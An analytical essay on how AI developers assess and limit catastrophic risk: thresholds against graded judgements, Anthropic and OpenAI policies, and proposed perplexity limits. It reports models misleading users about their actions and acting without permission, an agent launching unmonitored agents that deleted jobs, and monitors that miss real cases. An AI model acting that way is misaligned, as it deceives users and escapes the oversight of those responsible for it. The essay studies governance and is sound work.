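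Anthropic's August report contains a similar mixture of measurement and judgement:

| Measured | Judged |
|---|---|
| Model 2 finds the cause of 62.8% of a set of past research problems at Anthropic | A model would need about 85% to replace the research staff |
| A second stage of monitoring cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases loses most of the real ones | Safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe |
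| Training graded written reasoning by accident in a few per cent of episodes | The models are still unlikely to be good at acting covertly |

The figures in the left-hand column are useful, but nobody can calculate the right-hand column from them. The 85 per cent figure is a capability threshold, so Anthropic's graded assessment still includes one.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

A Risk Report can end with an estimate of any level of risk, whereas a safety case has to end with the conclusion that the system is safe enough. If the safety case's argument fails, developers shouldn't release the system.

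OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It admits that developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

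By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, when it knows least about a model's goals, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the products around it.

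At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. This assessment is graded, because stronger isolation can compensate for less confidence in a model's goals. But "sufficient" is a threshold, and OpenAI again puts no number on it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the threshold is met, whereas a British nuclear operator has to persuade a regulator.

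### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on the same day in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both. It sometimes misled users about its actions, continued without asking permission, and turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

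Jain also said that a model that gives up when it meets an obstacle is safe but lazy, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI had to balance the model's persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

"The bar" sounds like a threshold, and "trade-off" like a judgement of degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model finishes 800 tasks in 1,000 and exceeds its authority in 20, while the new one finishes 850 and exceeds its authority in 30. A company with a rule that no model may be less obedient than the last would hold the new one back. This rule sets a limit of zero on marginal risk, like the GAMAB principle for transport. A company that decided by degree would weigh the 50 more finished tasks against the 10 more violations, and would release the new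 model if the harm of one violation were less than five times the benefit of one finished task.

OpenAI's decision fits both a threshold rule and a graded one. The company hasn't published the scores or said how much better the model would have had to be. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users anyway. If so, safety and usefulness both counted against release, and the decision can't show which rule the company follows. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra and the talk of a bar make an unpublished threshold somewhat more likely. The best evidence for a graded rule would be OpenAI releasing a model despite slightly worse behaviour because it was much more useful, or holding one back despite better behaviour because it offered too little.

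OpenAI also gave up relatively little by holding the model back. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model for further training, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. A company could reasonably give up that much to avoid even a modest risk, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if holding back a model meant losing its place to a rival for a year.

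### Who checks the assessment

A graded assessment gives its writers more room for judgement than a threshold does, so it matters more who checks their work. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the company redacts a report significantly and the models are "highly capable", meaning able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Williams and Freund also doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would alarm the public as much as a pause would, especially if the same report explained why the company was carrying on.

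Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy contains soft commitments and hopes but nothing firm, so outsiders have to trust the company. That is a little too harsh, since Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do. But he is right that the policy depends on trust, because Anthropic can rewrite it and doesn't need any outsider to approve the level of risk the company reports.

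Outside reviews have found faults in these assessments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined what Anthropic's February report said about automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. By August, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low".

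The review of the August section on misalignment was more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such reviewers can test whether the report's conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't tell what evidence the company omitted. METR expects different terms in future.

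The reply to these critics is that companies find it easier to be honest when an unwelcome finding doesn't automatically stop their work. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a higher assessment could have forced a pause, and its staff felt strong pressure not to reach one. Since the policy changed, the company has raised ratings, corrected an old one and disclosed embarrassing failures. In one, an employee's agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring, on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The company noticed only because the agents deleted other people's computing jobs. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports and now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed so much that it didn't have to.

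This is good evidence that the new format encourages disclosure, but disclosure can still bring bad publicity, and a company may hide the findings that would hurt it most. Anthropic had also failed to notice for some time that its models could reach the open internet during tests, so its report would have been incomplete even if it had been fully honest. Anthropic could raise its rating for misalignment in August partly because it didn't have to do anything differently afterwards, but that same freedom makes the findings less useful as a restraint.

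### Where the benefits are counted

Anthropic comes close to explicitly weighing risk against benefit. In a February report, it said that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and the work kept the company in a position to do useful things. The section on the overall risk-benefit determination takes up less than one of the report's more than 100 pages.

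The August report reaches the same conclusion and has its own list of benefits, which according to Mowshowitz includes delaying the wide release of Mythos Preview, supporting safety laws, refusing certain military and surveillance uses, and publishing information about risks. Most of these come from having Anthropic among the leading AI companies rather than from any particular model. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the list but notes that the company can't be objective about whether it should exist.

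Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more concrete examples of benefits. Using Claude, people found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses it to produce a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks or deaths this prevented, and it would have to estimate that before it could subtract an expected loss from the benefits. It also publishes these benefits separately from the risks.

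None of these documents compares the benefits of a specific release with its risks. OpenAI's remarks about persistence and unauthorised behaviour come closest, because they concern a single model, but they give no figures. The companies therefore grade the risk but do not complete the calculation that graded framing requires.

A company-wide benefit is also easy to count more than once. Suppose staying among the leaders is worth 100, and each release has an expected loss of 9. A manager who compares 9 with 100 will approve every release, but by the twelfth the expected losses add up to 108. The company should credit each release only with what the company would lose by skipping it. If it would lose a tenth of that value, the benefit is 10, which barely exceeds the expected loss. If it would lose a twentieth, the benefit is 5, and the company should hold the model back.

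## Thresholds as commitments and as points of agreement

The best argument for thresholds, even for dangers that grow gradually, is that they make it harder for a company to justify a release by changing its estimates. A manager who has calculated that a release isn't worth its expected loss may redo the calculation after a rival announces a better model. Every figure in the calculation is an estimate, and when enough money is at stake, someone will find a reason to change one. With a threshold, the company can promise in advance to stop at a line, outsiders can check whether it stopped, and a regulator can punish it if it didn't.

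A useful promise is harder to make about degrees than about thresholds. A company that promises to release a model only if the benefits exceed the expected loss has promised to follow its own estimates of the benefits, the probability and the loss. Anyone who accuses it of breaking its word has to dispute those estimates. If the company instead promises to keep a new model from customers until an outside laboratory has tested it, an inspector only has to find out whether the test took place. But under this clearer promise, the company will sometimes hold back a good model or release a bad one, as with releases A and B.

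### Why some limits hold

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied how people settle on the same choice when they can't talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a time or place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's only special merit as a meeting place was that each person expected the other to think of it.

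Schelling thought that enemies find limits to war in a similar way. Both sides in Europe had poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield. He argued that a limit of "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom. Armies might have used gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these limits would have been reasonable. But an army that has to guess which limit its enemy has in mind is most likely to guess "no gas". If the two sides guess differently at first, they may lose the chance of any limit.

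A limit like this does not have to mark a sharp rise in danger. A small nuclear bomb can do less damage than a large raid with ordinary explosives, but Schelling argued that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was real because everyone recognised it. If a government used even one small nuclear bomb, its enemy would have no obvious point at which to expect it to stop.

The gas example is only one case, and fear of retaliation and doubts about gas as a weapon also help to explain why armies held back from using it. Armies could detect a gas attack within hours, whereas a company can train a model in secret. A conspicuous limit helps rivals agree, but they also need to be able to tell when someone breaks it.

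### Ten players and a hidden threshold

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how well groups avoid a shared catastrophe in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and gave each player enough money to buy 20 chips for a common pool. Ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players could announce beforehand how much they would give, but they didn't have to keep their word.

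When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups avoided the catastrophe. If each player buys 15 chips for €6 in total, the group reaches the threshold exactly. A player who then withholds one of the expensive chips saves €1 but loses €15, so everyone has a reason to contribute as long as they expect the others to. Groups also did well when they knew the threshold but not exactly how much they would lose by missing it.

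In another version, players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with each value equally likely. Most groups failed, and players gave less than they had pledged. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also pays the buyer €0.05, so a player who buys an expensive chip spends €1 to gain €0.20, while the group as a whole gains €2. If everyone bought all 20 of their chips, for €11 each, they would all be safe, but each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to others.

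A single operator using a bridge with an unknown breaking point can sensibly judge each extra tonne by how much it raises the risk of collapse, because that operator would bear the whole loss. If ten operators shared the bridge, each would count only their own tenth of the loss, and together they would overload it.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range, again with groups of ten. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, with a sharp change in between. The payoffs in the first experiment suggest why. Near the top of a range $w$ chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying only if

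$$\frac{15}{w} + 0.05 > 1$$

which requires a range narrower than about 16 chips. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 30 would therefore leave the players' incentives much as they were, while research that narrowed it to 10 would make it worth each player's while to contribute.

AI developers are in a worse position than the players who failed, because they don't agree on a range for the threshold. They could agree on a limit well below any plausible danger, but a company that crossed it wouldn't automatically suffer a disaster, so it would need another reason to stop. In the game with the wide range, a player who had agreed to buy all 20 chips could gain €8 by withholding the ten expensive ones. A fine of more than €8 would make that unprofitable. Developers who dispute where an AI threshold lies face no such fine, and they have no known danger to deter them.

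The players were students who met once and risked small sums. The leading AI companies are few, deal with each other for years and can respond when a rival breaks a commitment, which may make cooperation easier for them.

### Prices, limits, rules and standards

Martin Weitzman, whose work on fat tails came much later, gave economists a test for choosing between a fixed limit and a price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), he considers a regulator who doesn't know exactly what it will cost firms to comply. If the regulator sets a price on pollution, firms with unexpectedly high costs will clean up less than planned. If it sets a limit, they will clean up the planned amount, however much that costs. The advantage of the price over the limit is approximately

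$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the uncertainty about the cost of each further unit of clean-up. $C''$ is how fast that cost rises as firms do more, and $B''$, which is negative, is how fast the benefit of each further unit falls. If $\sigma^2$ is 100 and $C''$ is 2, the price is better by 12.5 when $B''$ is −1, and the limit is better by 100 when $B''$ is −10.

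A regulator should use a limit if a small shortfall in safety would do much more harm than expected, and a price if a mistake about costs would matter more. A limit is clearly better when harm jumps at a known point. But when the jump could lie anywhere in a wide range, expected harm rises at a steady rate, $B''$ is close to zero, and a price is better by Weitzman's formula. The formula therefore supports graded framing in the same situation where Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed. The two results are compatible because Weitzman assumes a regulator who can make everyone pay, and the groups had no such regulator.

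The price is also hard to collect for AI catastrophes. No company could pay for a pandemic after causing one, so the regulator would have to charge in advance, using a probability that nobody can estimate with confidence. A limit on what a company may do requires less information.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow instead asks when officials should decide what the law requires. Under a *rule*, such as a speed limit, they decide before people act, while under a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to investigate the matter in advance, but less to follow and enforce. If a rule costs 300 to write and 2 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 50 to write and 12 to apply, the rule becomes cheaper after 25 cases.

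Kaplow's test favours rules for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, such as checking customers' requests for help with weapons. It seems to favour standards for major releases, because there are few each year and each model is different. But a standard depends on a court being able to judge the case later and on the company fearing that judgment. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no such court or company. This is a strong reason to put more work into deciding in advance, even for a handful of releases.

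### A promise withdrawn

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required such a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old arrangement a "binary trigger" and quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

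Anthropic removed the promise in Version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that a company that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

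A company that pauses alone is like the player who buys expensive chips while nobody else does. If its pause doesn't slow the others, it loses a great deal and reduces the danger very little. This argument supports replacing an unconditional promise to pause with a conditional one, in which a company agrees to pause if its main rivals do and inspectors can confirm it. It gives less support to dropping the promise before there is a replacement.

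Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the promise in important decisions, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. Earlier versions of the policy had exceptions for reckless rivals, so the promise was never absolute. Still, there is good evidence that people rely on such practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, so that those companies will copy it.

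A broken promise can also do a lot of harm by reducing trust only slightly. For example, a rival might gain 10 if everyone held back and lose 30 if it held back alone. It should then hold back only if it thinks the others are more than 75 per cent likely to keep their word. If a withdrawn promise lowers its estimate from 80 to 70 per cent, the agreement fails.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after Version 3.0. Frequent revision helps a company that is still learning about a danger, but rivals can't plan around a policy that may change before their next model is ready.

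### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

The new policy still contains thresholds, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had reached one. The company was about to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic first said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an amendment filed on 10 November, it said it had met this threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

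A day earlier, the company had published a document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

Outside evaluators had reason to think that Anthropic was late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a separate METR study, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most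 of the acceleration. If AI accounted for 70 per cent of the extra speed, it alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. The best available measurement therefore can't show whether the company is above or below a threshold set at exactly double.

Other people can't easily check that measurement either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR as well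 as Anthropic.

Several new precautions followed. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

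It is hard to attribute these steps to the threshold. Amodei presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary moves towards laws he would like to see, and calls the waiting period an experiment. McCandlish had promised new safety measures on 5 November, before the company announced that it had met the threshold. That determination may have sped up the measures, but its clearest effect was the disclosure. Because the disclosure appeared in a prospectus, investors could sue if it was misleading, which gives it more legal force than most statements in a voluntary safety policy. Mowshowitz notes that the same prospectus says Amodei's earlier call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

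### A speed limit

Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human control. A waiting period is a threshold in time, easy to state and fairly easy to check. Parekh reports that the law Amodei proposes would set a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, and a controlled pace of development.

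In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. He compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down a little. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add between 360 and 540.

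Whether slowing down is enough depends on whether developers get any warning before a model becomes dangerous. Two weeks is enough for quick tests but not for many of the useful ones. OpenAI took 25 days to settle whether Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold, and the biology trial with novices ran for eight weeks. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks AI can be built safely, expects great benefits and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Those reasons don't explain why 14 days is the right length for a company that thinks the law should require at least 60 days.

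In Kaplow's terms, Amodei wants both rules and standards. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. This gives companies less reason to do only what the rules require, at least for harms small enough for them to pay for.

### A common measure

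On the same day, OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for two kinds of shared limit. One would restrict how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and would change as people become more capable and safety methods improve. The other is a series of capability thresholds that developers could cross only with adequate safeguards. To cross the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing.

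Altman and Brockman support shared limits for much the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise, which is that a careful company can fall behind if its rivals don't follow the same standards. They say OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. The pause also shows that a company will sometimes stop on its own, but rivals can't rely on a company to pause if it hasn't promised to.

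The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom points out. Its main measure, *perplexity*, comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay that Jakub Pachocki published eight days earlier.

A language model reads text in small pieces called *tokens* and gives a probability to each possible next one. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next, its average surprise over $N$ tokens is

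$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

This is the *log-perplexity*, and perplexity is $e^L$. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity would be 0.77 and its perplexity about 2.15. On average, its uncertainty would be about the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely answers. A lower score means better predictions.

Pachocki reports OpenAI's scores on its own internal code. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

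| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | New results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities that he can't predict |

He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he doesn't propose a number or a date for the limit. Unlike a limit on computing power, a perplexity limit would also cover models that improve through better training methods.

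By Schelling's reasoning, though, a limit of 0.70 is a "some gas" limit, because developers could argue just as well for 0.72 or 0.67. Nobody knows which new ability an AI would gain between those two values. A rule that no AI may build its successor without human control is closer to "no gas", although companies would still have to agree on what counts as control.

Thresholds also become harder to space as models improve. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove about a twentieth of the avoidable surprise, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth. Evenly spaced thresholds could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

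### How developers could game it

A perplexity limit would reverse a developer's usual incentive to score well on tests, because the developer would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. The easiest way to stay within the limit is to improve the model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure, such as step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

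A developer could also raise its model's log-perplexity by dividing text into longer tokens. If the model's total surprise over a 1,000-byte passage is 190, its log-perplexity is 0.76 when the passage is divided into 250 tokens and 0.95 when it is divided into 200. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring surprise per byte instead, which would be the same in both cases.

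Making a model hedge would not be difficult either. If its developer took 5 per cent of the probability from every prediction and spread it over nonsense, the log-perplexity would rise by about 0.05, for example from 0.68 to 0.73. The model would still rank the sensible answers in the same order. Developers could also leave out training data that resembles the test, or submit an earlier version of a model and use a better one internally.

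Independent testers could prevent much of this if they chose the text, kept it secret and had direct access to the models a company actually uses. Microsoft has shown that comparisons between companies are possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran one of its models on OpenAI's test, divided the text in the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. But companies won't normally share their internal code with competitors, so a common test would need different material and a neutral organization to manage it. No version of the test would capture improvements from reasoning, so a perplexity limit also needs a second limit on what the finished model can do.

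The waiting period also has loopholes, since a company could delay declaring that training had finished or decide that a model didn't quite advance the frontier. Graded assessments are no harder to evade. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own policy.

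Better checks also reduce the punishment needed to enforce a threshold. If breaking a limit is worth 50 million dollars to a company and inspectors catch one breach in five, a fine has to exceed 250 million to deter it. If they catch four in five, about 63 million is enough. When a breach could put a company years ahead of its rivals, the fine needed at the lower detection rate might be more than the company could pay.
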